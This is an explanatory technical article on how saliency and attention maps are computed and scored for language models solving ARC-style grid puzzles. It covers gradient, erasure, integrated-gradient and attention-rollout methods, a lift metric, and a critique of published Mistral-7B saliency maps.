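# Saliency and attention maps on in-context grid tasks: what they show about whether a language model has found the rule

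## Grid tasks in a prompt and what it means to find the rule

A grid task is a puzzle made of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few solved pairs, in which the same unstated rule turns each input grid into its output grid, and has to produce the output for a new input. The standard collection is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 to compare how people and machines learn from very few examples. Language models can attempt these puzzles because the grids are easy to write as text, with a digit for each colour. The solved pairs go into the prompt as in-context examples, and the model has to infer the rule from them without retraining.

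Researchers sometimes map a prompt to see what a model based its answer on. The map shades each grid cell by how much it influenced the answer (a saliency map) or by how much attention it received (an attention map). If the dark cells are the ones that the rule changes, the map may be evidence that the model found the rule, depending on how the model takes in a grid and what "found the rule" means.

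### A small puzzle as text

ARC grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*). A puzzle usually has two to five solved pairs. The puzzle below is smaller than most. Zero is the black background, and the other digits are colours.

```
Input:
70000
70000
00000
Output:
00700
00700
00000

Input:
00000
09900
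00000
Output:
00000
00099
00000

Input:
00000
00200
00200
Output:
00000
00002
00002

Input:
00000
00000
06000
Output:
```

The block moves two cells to the right, so the answer has the 6 in the fourth column of the bottom row. Another rule, "slide to the right edge", also fits the second and third examples but would put the 6 in the fifth column. Only the first example rules it out, because the 7s there stop in the middle of the grid.

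The same puzzle can be written as text in many ways. Wu and colleagues put each grid in nested brackets with commas between the cells, and open the prompt with a key to the colours. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, tried digits and colour words with various separators on 50 of the easier ARC tasks. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 solved 5 tasks when the cells were unseparated digits and 12 when they were colour words separated by commas. The puzzles were the same, so such scores depend partly on format and not only on reasoning ability.

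Before a language model processes a prompt, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and passes the model a list of their numbers. Whether one cell makes one token depends on the tokeniser. According to *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), LLaMA's tokeniser gives every digit its own token, GPT-2's does so if a space precedes the digit, and the one behind OpenAI's chat models of the time could merge neighbouring digits, with no reliable way to stop it. Merging can help the model. In *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), OpenAI models were better at placing a marked cell in a field of dots when long runs of dots fused into single tokens, probably because that left less to count. But merging makes saliency and attention maps less detailed, because a token that covers three cells gets one score for all three.

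In the simplest case, each cell and each row break is one token. In a grid of width $w$, the cell in row $r$ and column $c$ (both counted from zero) then comes $r(w+1)+c$ tokens after the grid's first cell. Its right-hand neighbour is always one token later, and the cell below it is $w+1$ tokens later, which is six in this puzzle and 31 in the widest ARC grids. Commas between cells would roughly double this vertical distance. The two 9s in the second example are adjacent tokens, but the two 7s in the first, which a person sees at once as a vertical bar, have four zeros and a row break between them.

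### From tokens to an answer

Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so it writes the output grid cell by cell from the top left.

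Information passes from one position to another through attention heads, of which each layer has several. From the hidden state at position $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i$. From every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Each of these is the hidden state multiplied by a matrix that the model learned in training. Then

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

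where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The number $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of its attention that the head gives to position $j$. If three positions have scaled products of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. The head multiplies the weighted sum $o_i$ by one more learned matrix and adds the result to the hidden state at $i$.

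An attention map plots the weights $a_{ij}$. It doesn't show the values $v_j$, so a position can have a large weight and still contribute very little. After the first layer, the hidden state at a cell's position also contains information that earlier heads added from other positions.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one such computation in ordinary prose rather than grids. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in the right places in fixed-width text, although it receives only token numbers. After the first layer, a linear formula fitted to the hidden state recovers the number of characters since the last line break almost exactly (R² of 0.985). Certain attention heads then compare this count with the line width, so that the product of query and key is large when a given amount of room is left. When the researchers overwrote the count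 in the hidden states, the model's line breaking changed accordingly. In a grid written with one character per cell, the number of characters since the last line break is the column number, so flat text does not prevent a model from tracking columns, though doing so takes computation that rows do not require.

### Why columns are harder than rows

The formula above does not include token positions. Most current models add them through rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so that their product depends on the distance between the two tokens. This works much better for a head that always attends to the previous token than for one that attends to the cell above, because that cell is $w+1$ tokens back and $w$ changes from puzzle to puzzle.

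Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, make this argument about copying a string, where the distance back to the original token depends on the string's length. They argue that models then fall back on finding an earlier stretch that resembles the current one and repeating whatever followed it. This shortcut fails on repetitive strings, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed to copy a substantial fraction of them, even though the strings were well within the length the models can handle. The researchers' remedy was to give each token a row number and a column number. They did not test ARC puzzles, but a grid that is mostly background is a very repetitive string.

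*Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023), an early account of the flattening method, expressed hope that models would pick up patterns across rows despite the flattening, and the best model it tested solved 85 ARC problems. Xu and colleagues then tested this directly by rotating puzzles with clearly horizontal or vertical objects by 90 degrees and comparing GPT-4's results on the two versions. They also replaced the grids with lists of objects and their attributes. The numbers are puzzles solved out of 50.

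| Puzzle type | Grid as text, horizontal | Grid as text, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

GPT-4 is an old model by now, but the comparison is hard to explain away, since a rotated puzzle has the same rule except for direction. GPT-4's higher scores with object lists are partly due to the separate ARC solver that produced the lists. For each task, the solver chose the way of dividing up the grid that best suited the solution, so part of the problem was solved before GPT-4 saw anything. This help doesn't explain why the gap between horizontal and vertical tasks nearly closed.

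Newer evidence comes from models trained on a known operation, so they have to read the grid but not find the rule. In *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, Lo, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model to transpose matrices (turn rows into columns). With text input, it got 92.7% exactly right at 12 by 12 but only 0.8% at 20 by 20. A sister model with a vision encoder, which received the same matrices as images, got 90.8% at the larger size. Images of the flattened string led to worse results than plain text, so the layout seems to matter more than the switch to images.

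Presenting the grids as images doesn't always help, though. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 100 ARC tasks in several formats, and it solved 19 as text and 1 when it had to read the grids from an image and answer in text.

### Current scores

The best models have largely overcome these difficulties. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original kind of puzzle, and 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Claude Fable 5.2 has 98.5% and 93.8%. Smaller models score lower, with Qwen3.8-27B at 87.5% and 42.4%. The winning ARC-AGI-2 score in the foundation's yearly competition rose from 24% in 2025 (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaces solved pairs with interactive environments, and scores on it depend heavily on the surrounding software.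 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning between requests. Wu and colleagues published saliency maps for a much weaker model, Mistral-7B, which solved 2 of their 100 ARC tasks.

### Four claims about understanding

People who say that a model understands a grid task can mean at least four different things.

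They may mean only that certain tokens influenced the answer. In the puzzle above, moving the 7s in the first output grid might lower the probability of a 6 in the fourth column. A saliency map is an attempt to estimate this kind of causal effect of the prompt on one output token. The effect can be strong even when the model does something crude, such as copying the test grid unchanged, because the 6 in that grid then heavily influences the output.

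The claim that the model compared inputs with outputs is stronger than the claim that both influenced its answer. The 7s move from the first column of the input to the third column of the output, which neither grid shows alone. The model has to combine the two positions, for instance through a head that attends from the 7 in the output back to the 7 in the input and picks up its column. Influence isn't enough to show that this happened, because a model could use the example outputs only to learn what size the answer should be, and use the inputs for some unrelated purpose, and cells in both would still show up as influential.

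Another claim is that the model holds the rule internally, meaning that some hidden state represents "two to the right", stays much the same whether the block is a 7 or a 9, and would change where the model puts the 6 if a researcher altered it. A model could compare every pair correctly and still end up with only three separate facts about three blocks. It could also hold the wrong rule, such as "slide to the right edge", which a careful comparison of the second and third examples might well produce.

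Finally, finding the rule can mean that the model applies it to new grids. We can test this from the model's answers alone, without access to its internals, but a single answer is a poor test. If the 6 had started in the third column, both rules would have put it in the same place. A good test needs several new grids on which the rival rules give different answers.

A model can read a grid and still miss how it was changed. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on puzzles in which a block moves, part of ARAOC, their set of one-operation puzzles. GPT-4o could state the size of a grid every time and locate the coloured block in 91% of cases, but it solved only 13% of the puzzles. Replacing the matrices with lists of coordinates raised that to 53%, so the format caused much of the difficulty.

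Correct answers are also ambiguous. In Xu and colleagues' main test, GPT-4 solved 13 tasks from text grids but gave correct reasoning for only 3 of them. A model's written reasoning need not match its hidden states, so the other 10 don't prove that GPT-4 lacked the rule, but they suggest that a correct grid is weaker evidence that a model has found the rule. A model may also find the rule and still get the answer wrong. Xu and colleagues treat carrying out a rule as a separate ability from working it out, and a single wrong cell makes an ARC answer wrong.

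## How saliency and attention maps are computed and scored

A saliency map estimates how much each part of the input influenced one output token, such as the 6 in the puzzle above, while an attention map shows weights that the model computed while producing its answer. Both kinds of map depend on several choices by the researcher, so two maps of the same answer can look quite different.

### Gradients

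Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, the vector that the token starts out as, and let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model assigns to output token $y$. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i}\,p(y)$ has one entry for each number in the embedding, which gives the rate at which the probability changes when that number changes slightly. The simplest saliency score, the gradient norm, is the sum of the absolute values of these entries:

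$$S_i=\lVert\nabla_{e_i}\,p(y)\rVert_1$$

Wu and colleagues made their saliency maps with a gradient method that Karen Simonyan and colleagues introduced in 2013 for image classifiers. The method scores all the tokens with one forward pass and one backward pass through the model. The gradient norm measures how sensitive the probability is to a token, but not whether the token raises or lowers it. The gradient also describes a small change to the token's embedding, which is artificial because a slightly altered embedding of a 7 is not the embedding of any other colour.

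Input×gradient multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself, at the same cost:

$$S_i=e_i\cdot\nabla_{e_i}\,p(y)$$

These scores can be positive or negative. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the formula is a first-order estimate of how much the model's output differs between the actual input and an input of zeros. The estimate is exact for a linear model but can be far off for any other. The scores also depend on the length of the embedding. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) suspect in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* that this length mostly reflects properties unrelated to the rule, such as how common a token is.

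Integrated gradients replace the single gradient with an average over many. The researcher picks a reference prompt $E'$, often all zeros, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual prompt $E$:

$$S_i=(e_i-e'_i)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{e_i}\,p\big(y\mid E'+\alpha(E-E')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the difference between the probability of $y$ for the actual prompt and for the reference. In practice, a sum over a limited number of steps replaces the integral. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use 20 steps, which requires about 20 times as much computation as a gradient norm. Most points on the line don't correspond to any text. Ye and colleagues suspect that this makes the method less suitable for prompts with examples, since a prompt halfway to zero may no longer represent the same task.

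The scores also depend on the choice of reference. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing it according to the difference one wants to explain, and they use the black background for images of handwritten digits. The equivalent for a grid task would be a prompt in which every cell is 0. But a cell that already contains a 0 then matches the reference, so it scores exactly zero. This includes the cells a block has just left, which are as much a part of the change as the cells it moved to.

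### Erasure and contrast

Erasure measures an effect directly. The researcher removes token $i$ from the prompt $X$, runs the model again and takes the difference:

$$S_i=p(y\mid X)-p(y\mid X_{\neg i})$$

Deleting a cell would move every later cell up one place, so the columns would no longer line up. Ye and colleagues avoid this by leaving the token in place and setting all attention to it to zero in every layer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also keeps the position, but averages over all the tokens that could have stood there. On a grid, that average would cover only ten colours. Overwriting a 7 with a 0 is simpler, but it gives the model a different example, with part of the block missing, which may suggest a different rule.

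Erasure takes one forward pass for each part removed, plus one for the intact prompt. Removing each cell of a 144-cell prompt in turn takes 145 passes, while removing three whole examples in turn takes four.

All of these scores can rate a token highly because it supports any answer of the right kind. A row break may help the model to write a digit at all, without making a 6 more likely than a 0. Contrastive attribution therefore compares the chosen token $y$ with a named alternative $y'$. For erasure and input×gradient the contrastive score is

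$$S_i^*=S_i(y)-S_i(y')$$

For the gradient norm, the subtraction has to come before the norm:

$$S_i^*=\lVert\nabla_{e_i}\big(p(y)-p(y')\big)\rVert_1$$

Suppose the model gives the 6 a probability of 0.6 and a 0 in the same place a probability of 0.3. If erasing the first example changes these to 0.4 and 0.5, its plain score is 0.2 and its contrastive score is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4. If erasing a row break lowers both probabilities by 0.1, its plain score is 0.1 and its contrastive score is zero. The comparison takes almost no extra computation, because one forward pass gives the probabilities of all possible tokens. The same subtraction can be used in integrated gradients, although Ye and colleagues applied it only to the other methods.

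### When two examples show the same thing

A prompt often contains more evidence than the model needs. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for two examples that show the same rule, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and suppose that either is enough:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$$

When both inputs are present, the output is 1. Erasing either one leaves the output at 1, so erasure gives each input a score of zero. The gradient is also zero, because the inputs sum to 2, which is well past the point where the function levels off. Shrikumar and colleagues use this function to show that erasure and gradient methods can both miss inputs that matter.

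Integrated gradients handle this case better. On the line from (0,0) to (1,1), the gradient for each input is 1 over the first half, where the inputs' sum is below 1, and 0 over the second half. Each input therefore gets 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full output. The second and third examples in the sliding-block puzzle are redundant in this way, since both leave the same two rules open. An erasure map could show almost nothing on either, even if the model used both.

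Integrated gradients can give an input a score of zero even when the output needs both inputs. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 0.9), the second input is the smaller one all along the line from zero, so it gets the whole 0.9 and the first gets nothing. Erasure gives each input a score of 0.9, because removing either one reduces the output to zero. Comparing an input grid with its output grid requires both grids, so a low score for one of them doesn't prove that the model ignored it.

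Another way to deal with redundancy is to erase several parts at once. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remove parts of a text, record the effect on the log probability of later parts, and fit a linear model with one coefficient per part. With single removals only, the two redundant examples would get coefficients of zero. If the data also include the removal of both, the least-squares fit gives each 0.5. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of parts. The extended version of the method tries only as many random pairs as there are parts, so with 50 parts, any particular pair has only about a 4% chance of being tried.

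*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes only one comparison, between the original prompt and a version in which an end-of-text token replaces every token under study. It then works backwards through the model, using the slope between the two runs, which is the change in a step's output divided by the change in its input. Ordinary backpropagation instead multiplies slopes taken at a single point. In the example, the sum goes from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1, so the slope is 0.5 and each input gets a score of 0.5. In general, scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to the measured difference between the two runs.

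| Method | Score of each redundant example | Cost for one output token |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Input×gradient | 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 0.5 | about 20 forward and 20 backward passes |
| Erasure, one part at a time | 0 | 1 forward pass per part, plus 1 |
| DeltaTrace | 0.5 | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |

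### Attention maps

To make an attention map for an output token, a researcher reads the attention weights at the position just before it, where the model computes the prediction. Each head has its own weights, so Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 336 heads, gives 336 possible maps for each output cell. Researchers usually sum or average these maps, and Walker and Ewetz sum over all heads and layers. Combining the maps may hide what matters most, because a head that links the 7 in an output grid to the 7 in the matching input grid has a weight of only 1/336 in the average.

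Raw weights also tend to concentrate on tokens that are irrelevant to the task. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) describes these attention sinks as a persistent concentration on early positions, often the first, regardless of their content, and notes that sinks can dominate attention maps. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) summarises the standard explanation, which is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is useful to that head. According to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens. In Llama-2-7B, the weight on the first token is low in the earliest layers and rises sharply around layer 2, together with the size of that token's hidden state.

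A researcher can exclude attention sinks and rescale the remaining weights, but has to find the sinks in each model first. The GPT-2 study concludes that different architectures produce sinks through different mechanisms. Sinks can form on special tokens as well as early ones, and some newer designs reduce them by letting a head suppress its own output, as *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports.

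A layer's attention map also doesn't show how earlier layers have already moved information between positions. Suppose that in layer 1 a row break gives 0.8 of its attention to a 7 in the same row and 0.2 to itself. In layer 2, the answer position gives 0.9 to the row break and 0.1 to itself. The map for layer 2 shows nothing on the 7, although the answer position may have received the 7's colour through the row break.

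Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, traces such paths. It averages the heads in each layer into a matrix $\bar A^{(l)}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ because each position also keeps its own hidden state, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R^{(l)}=\tfrac12\big(\bar A^{(l)}+I\big)\,R^{(l-1)},\qquad R^{(0)}=I$$

If the answer position attended only to itself in layer 1, it gets 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 from the 7, 0.27 from the row break and 0.55 from itself. Rollout needs only the forward pass. But it mixes attention and the old hidden state equally by convention, and the model may not combine them that way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, also object that the method assumes attention combines linearly across layers. Rollout leaves out the value vectors too, so it treats every attention weight as if it carried the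 same amount of information.

The size of the value vector can reverse the order of two positions. A weight of 0.9 on a value of size 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of size 2 contributes 0.2. The attention map would highlight the position that contributes less. A value-weighted map corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the length of what the head writes:

$$c_{ij}^{(h)}=a_{ij}^{(h)}\,\lVert W_O^{(h)}v_j^{(h)}\rVert$$

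Here $W_O^{(h)}$ is the learned matrix that head $h$ applies to its output. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, tested the correction on 85 ordinary documents with Qwen2.5-0.5B. They averaged attention over heads and output positions, then compared the result with a gradient-based measure of how strongly the model's outputs depended on each input token. The rank correlation was 0.635 with value weighting and 0.534 without it. Adding up lengths ignores cancellation between heads with opposing outputs, but in four finished models this cancellation reduced the total by at most 17%.

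They also found that, on the same document, the averaged attention maps of 67 models from 0.27 to 117 billion parameters agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.87 between each model and the consensus of the others. A map averaged this heavily mostly reflects the text. If the same held on grid tasks, such a map would look similar for a model that solves the puzzle and one that doesn't, so it would be weak evidence of understanding. But the documents were ordinary text and the averages covered all output positions, so the result may not apply to a map for one answer cell.

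Zhang and colleagues turn attention into a saliency method by changing it. Their Attention Bias Optimization adds a number $\alpha_j$ to every attention score for token $j$ before the softmax, the same number in all heads and layers. It then searches for the biases that minimise

$$-\log p(y\mid\alpha)+\lambda\sum_j\sigma(\alpha_j)$$

The first term rewards biases that make the output token $y$ more likely. The second penalizes raising the biases on many tokens at once. In this term, $\sigma$ maps each bias into the range from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Using separate biases for each head and layer made the search less stable without improving the scores. The search takes many forward and backward passes for each output token, and its results vary somewhat from run to run.

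The biases show which tokens would make the answer more likely if they received more attention, and these need not be the tokens that produced it. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues took 50 mathematics problems that a model had got wrong by misreading the question and picked out the misread words by hand. When they raised the attention to those words, the model solved 45 of the problems. The extra attention helped because the model had neglected those words. In a grid task, a large bias on a changed cell could likewise mark a cell that the model had hardly used.

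### Which output cell, and how to add up the scores

The puzzle's answer has 15 cells, and 14 of them are 0. A map for the 0 in the top left corner provides little evidence about the rule, because almost any rule puts a 0 there. Maps are more informative for cells where a rival rule gives a different value from the correct one. "Slide to the right edge" gives a 0 in the fourth column of the bottom row, where the correct answer has the 6. Copying the test grid unchanged gives a 6 in the second column, where the correct answer has a 0. The choice of rival rule therefore determines which cell to explain and which alternative value to use in a contrastive score.

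The best cell to explain is the first one where the rules give different values, because the model can use what it has already written to produce later cells. Once it has written the upper row of a 2×2 block, for example, it can copy the lower row from the line above. A map for the lower row might then highlight the model's own output and hardly any of the examples, even if the model had worked out the rule earlier. A map for the whole grid, computed from the sum of its cells' log probabilities, mixes the few informative cells with many routine ones.

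To find out which example mattered, a researcher also has to combine the cell scores into one score per example. Adding them up favours large grids, since a 30×30 grid gets 100 times the total of a 3×3 grid with the same score per cell. Averaging removes this advantage, but then one highly influential cell in a 30×30 grid barely raises the score. Ye and colleagues added up the scores, and found the same overall pattern when they took each example's highest score instead. Their examples were only a few tokens long, so size mattered much less than it would in ARC. Signed scores can also cancel out, so a cell with +0.3 and another with −0.3 add up to zero, just like two cells with no influence.

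### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, so the answer cell depends heavily on text the model has just produced. Ye and colleagues measured this with Gemma-2-27B on a rule-finding task with numbers, in which the model had to decide between adding and multiplying. For the final answer, 82.1% of the erasure score fell on the reasoning and the rest on the prompt. The reasoning's share was 42.9% with integrated gradients, 35.4% with the gradient norm and 23.0% with input×gradient. The methods thus disagree widely even on how much of the explanation lies in the prompt.

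A common shortcut is to score all the earlier tokens and discard the scores on the reasoning. Walker and Ewetz argue that this loses every influence that passed through the reasoning, and they trace it back to the prompt instead. They score each generated token against everything before it, set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. This gives a matrix $A$ of direct influences, and the total influence over all paths is

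$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

Suppose a sentence in the reasoning depends 90% on the first example and 10% on the second, and the answer depends 80% on that sentence and 20% directly on the second example. The shortcut credits only the second example. Tracing the paths gives the first example 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the second 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on school mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added. They measured what proportion of the relevant sentences received roughly their fair share of the score. With erasure on Llama 3 8B, this proportion rose from 26% to 44%. However, the method discards negative scores, so an example that counts against a wrong rule doesn't show up unless it also supports something. The formula also assumes that influence passes proportionally along each path.

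Other methods from 2026 aim to make such tracing faster or more precise. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace importance back through the reasoning step by step, more than 130 times faster than existing methods. They found that even a single step back improved the results. For images, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also counts both the input's direct influence and its influence through the reasoning, which would suit grids shown as pictures.

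Liang and colleagues treat the reasoning and the answer as one fixed response and explain its total log probability, so the scores include the prompt's effect on the reasoning. They compared methods by masking the highest-scoring tokens first and measuring how quickly the response became less likely. With Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace gave the best result on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. It also works on Qwen3.5-9B, in which some layers replace ordinary attention with a running memory. Those layers have no softmax weights to plot, so an attention map covers only the model's other layers. But when the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens, the total log probability also depends on its exact wording, and the few answer cells of interest may contribute very little.

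Scores for whole sentences are easier to interpret. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, found that a few sentences have an outsized effect on the rest of the reasoning, typically those in which the model plans or backtracks. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* applies integrated gradients to whole segments, on the grounds that only a small fraction of a long trace contributes meaningfully to the answer. Wei and colleagues score every sentence against all earlier sentences and the parts of the prompt, using the average log probability per token so that long sentences don't count for more. The number of forward passes grows only linearly with the number of parts. On a grid task, their method could explain the sentence in which the model first states the rule, which may be more informative than explaining the answer cell.

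Most of these methods keep the written reasoning fixed. If the reasoning contains the words "the block moves two cells to the right", removing an example from the prompt will hardly change the answer, even though the model might never have written those words without that example. To test this, a researcher has to remove the example and have the model write its reasoning again many times, because the text varies from run to run. Wei and colleagues avoid this resampling because it takes far more computation.

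### Scoring a map by lift

Looking at a map and judging that the dark cells are in the right places leaves much to the eye. Lift turns the judgement into a number. Let $T$ be the set of all cell tokens in the examples, $C$ the changed cells among them, and $S_i$ scores that are zero or positive:

$$\text{lift}=\frac{\sum_{i\in C}S_i\,\big/\,\sum_{i\in T}S_i}{|C|\,/\,|T|}$$

A lift of 1 means that the changed cells' share of the map's total over all cells equals their share of the number of cells. Counting only cells makes sense because punctuation can take up much of a map. Zhang and colleagues found a lot of saliency on function words and punctuation in ordinary text. In the nested brackets that Wu and colleagues use, brackets and commas outnumber the cells if each is a separate token.

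For example, three pairs of 4×6 grids contain 144 cell tokens. If a 2×2 block moves two cells to the right in each pair, it leaves four positions and fills four others, so eight positions change. Each position appears in both the input and the output, which gives 16 changed tokens per pair and 48 in all, or a third of the cell tokens. A map with half its total on the changed tokens has a lift of 1.5 (one half divided by one third). The highest possible lift is 3, when the map's entire total is on those tokens.

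Zhang and colleagues similarly measure the share of a map that falls on the relevant parts of a long text and compare it with an even spread. When they lengthened the text from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, this share fell from 41.75% to 18.83% for Attention Bias Optimization on LLaMA-2-7B. But the relevant parts also shrank from 7.5% of the text to 1.88%, so the lift, which is the ratio of the two percentages, rose from about 5.6 to 10. Lifts are therefore hard to compare between puzzles with different proportions of changed cells.

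A high lift can also have a trivial cause. In the puzzle with one block, every coloured cell is a changed cell, so a map that marked all the coloured cells would reach the maximum lift of 3 even if the model had not detected any movement. Adding a stationary second 2×2 block to every grid makes it easier to distinguish a map that marks changed cells from one that marks all coloured cells.

| What the map marks | Lift with the moving block only | Lift with an added unmoved block |
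|---|---|---|
| All cells equally | 1 | 1 |
| All coloured cells equally | 3 | 1.5 |
| Only the moving block | 3 | 3 |

With the unmoved block in place, only half of the coloured cells change, so a map that simply favours coloured cells could have a lift of 1.5. The researcher can also remove the effect of colour by calculating lift over the coloured cells alone. A map that marks all of them equally then has a lift of 1, and one that marks only the moving block has a lift of 2.

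## Maps of single grid tasks

In February 2025, Wu and colleagues published two saliency maps of a language model working on grid puzzles, one for a wrong answer and one for a right answer. The cells that the rule changes have low scores in the first map and high scores in the second. The researchers inferred that language models fail at such puzzles partly because they don't identify the relevant information in the examples. Two maps are weak evidence for this, though it may well be true. Several results in the same paper suggest other causes.

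### The puzzles and the two maps

The puzzles come from ARAOC. Wu and colleagues built it by going through the ARC tasks by hand and picking out six simple operations that, combined, account for most of the rules. Each operation has 100 puzzles, and each puzzle has three solved pairs and one test grid. The table gives the percentage that two of the models solved.

| Operation | What happens to the grid | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o |
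|---|---|---|---|
| Move | A block moves some cells in one of eight directions | 2 | 13 |
| Change Color | A block takes another colour | 15 | 98 |
| Copy | A second copy of a block appears elsewhere | 2 | 15 |
| Mirror | A mirror image joins the grid on one side | 1 | 12 |
| Fill Internal | The inside of a closed shape takes a colour | 9 | 96 |
| Scale | A copy of the whole grid replaces each coloured cell | 0 | 2 |

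Mistral-7B, the model in the maps, failed nearly all the tasks, and far stronger models now exist. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Mini, a small model from November 2026, at 84.5% on ARC-AGI-1. A model that solves these puzzles may use the examples quite differently from Mistral-7B.

The first map is for a Move puzzle with the same colours and rule as the sliding-block puzzle above, but on larger grids. Mistral should have moved the 6 two cells to the right but left it where it was. Wu and colleagues computed the saliency of the prompt for one token of this answer. The moved parts of the examples, such as the 7s in the first one, had low scores, and the unchanged parts had higher ones. The researchers think this emphasis led Mistral to wrongly treat the 6 as unchanged too.

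The second map is for a Change Color puzzle that Mistral solved. The 8 in the test grid, which had to change colour, scored high, and so did the cells that changed in the examples. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had gathered enough information about the task.

### Problems with the inference

The two maps differ in whether the answer was right, but they also come from different operations, and that alone could make them look different. Suppose a map highlights all coloured cells equally and nothing else. In a Change Color puzzle with one block, every coloured cell changes, so all the highlighting falls on cells that change. In a Move puzzle, a block three columns wide that slides two columns overlaps its old position by one column, and the cells in that column keep their colour. Only two thirds of the highlighting then falls on cells that change, although the model may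 have treated both puzzles in the same way.

Comparing right and wrong answers within one operation would avoid this. Mistral got 85 Change Color puzzles wrong, and a map of one of those answers would at least show whether high scores on the changed cells also occur when the model fails. It got two Move puzzles right, so a successful move could have been mapped too.

Unchanged cells can also get most of a map's total simply because they outnumber the changed ones. ARAOC's Move grids average about ten by ten cells. If a 3×3 block slides two columns in a grid of that size, 12 of the 100 cells change, so an even map puts 88% of its total on unchanged cells. A map with 20% on the changed cells would put four times as much on the unchanged ones, yet its lift would be about 1.7, since 20% is about 1.7 times the 12% expected from an even map. Wu and colleagues seem to have judged the shading by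 eye, which might avoid this problem, but nobody can check without numbers.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complain that many saliency studies lack a baseline showing what the map would look like if the model had learned nothing. They point to work on image classifiers by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who replaced all of a network's learned weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that doesn't use the network. People find edges informative, so the maps looked sensible anyway. On a grid, maps could similarly highlight the coloured cells and look sensible whatever the model had learned.

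*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this worry to other ways of explaining neural networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. In the paper's own example, a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the internal activity of a language model with random weights. This doesn't show that the Mistral maps are artefacts, but without a map of the same puzzle from a copy of Mistral with random weights, which would have been easy to make, it's hard to know how much of the pattern comes from the puzzle's layout.

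Wu and colleagues measure gradients, though their statement that Mistral does not "focus" much on the moved parts sounds like one about attention. A cell that the model used can have a small gradient if another example shows the same thing. All three examples in this puzzle show a block moving to the right, so the low scores on the 7s could mean that Mistral ignored them, or that the 9s and 2s made them redundant.

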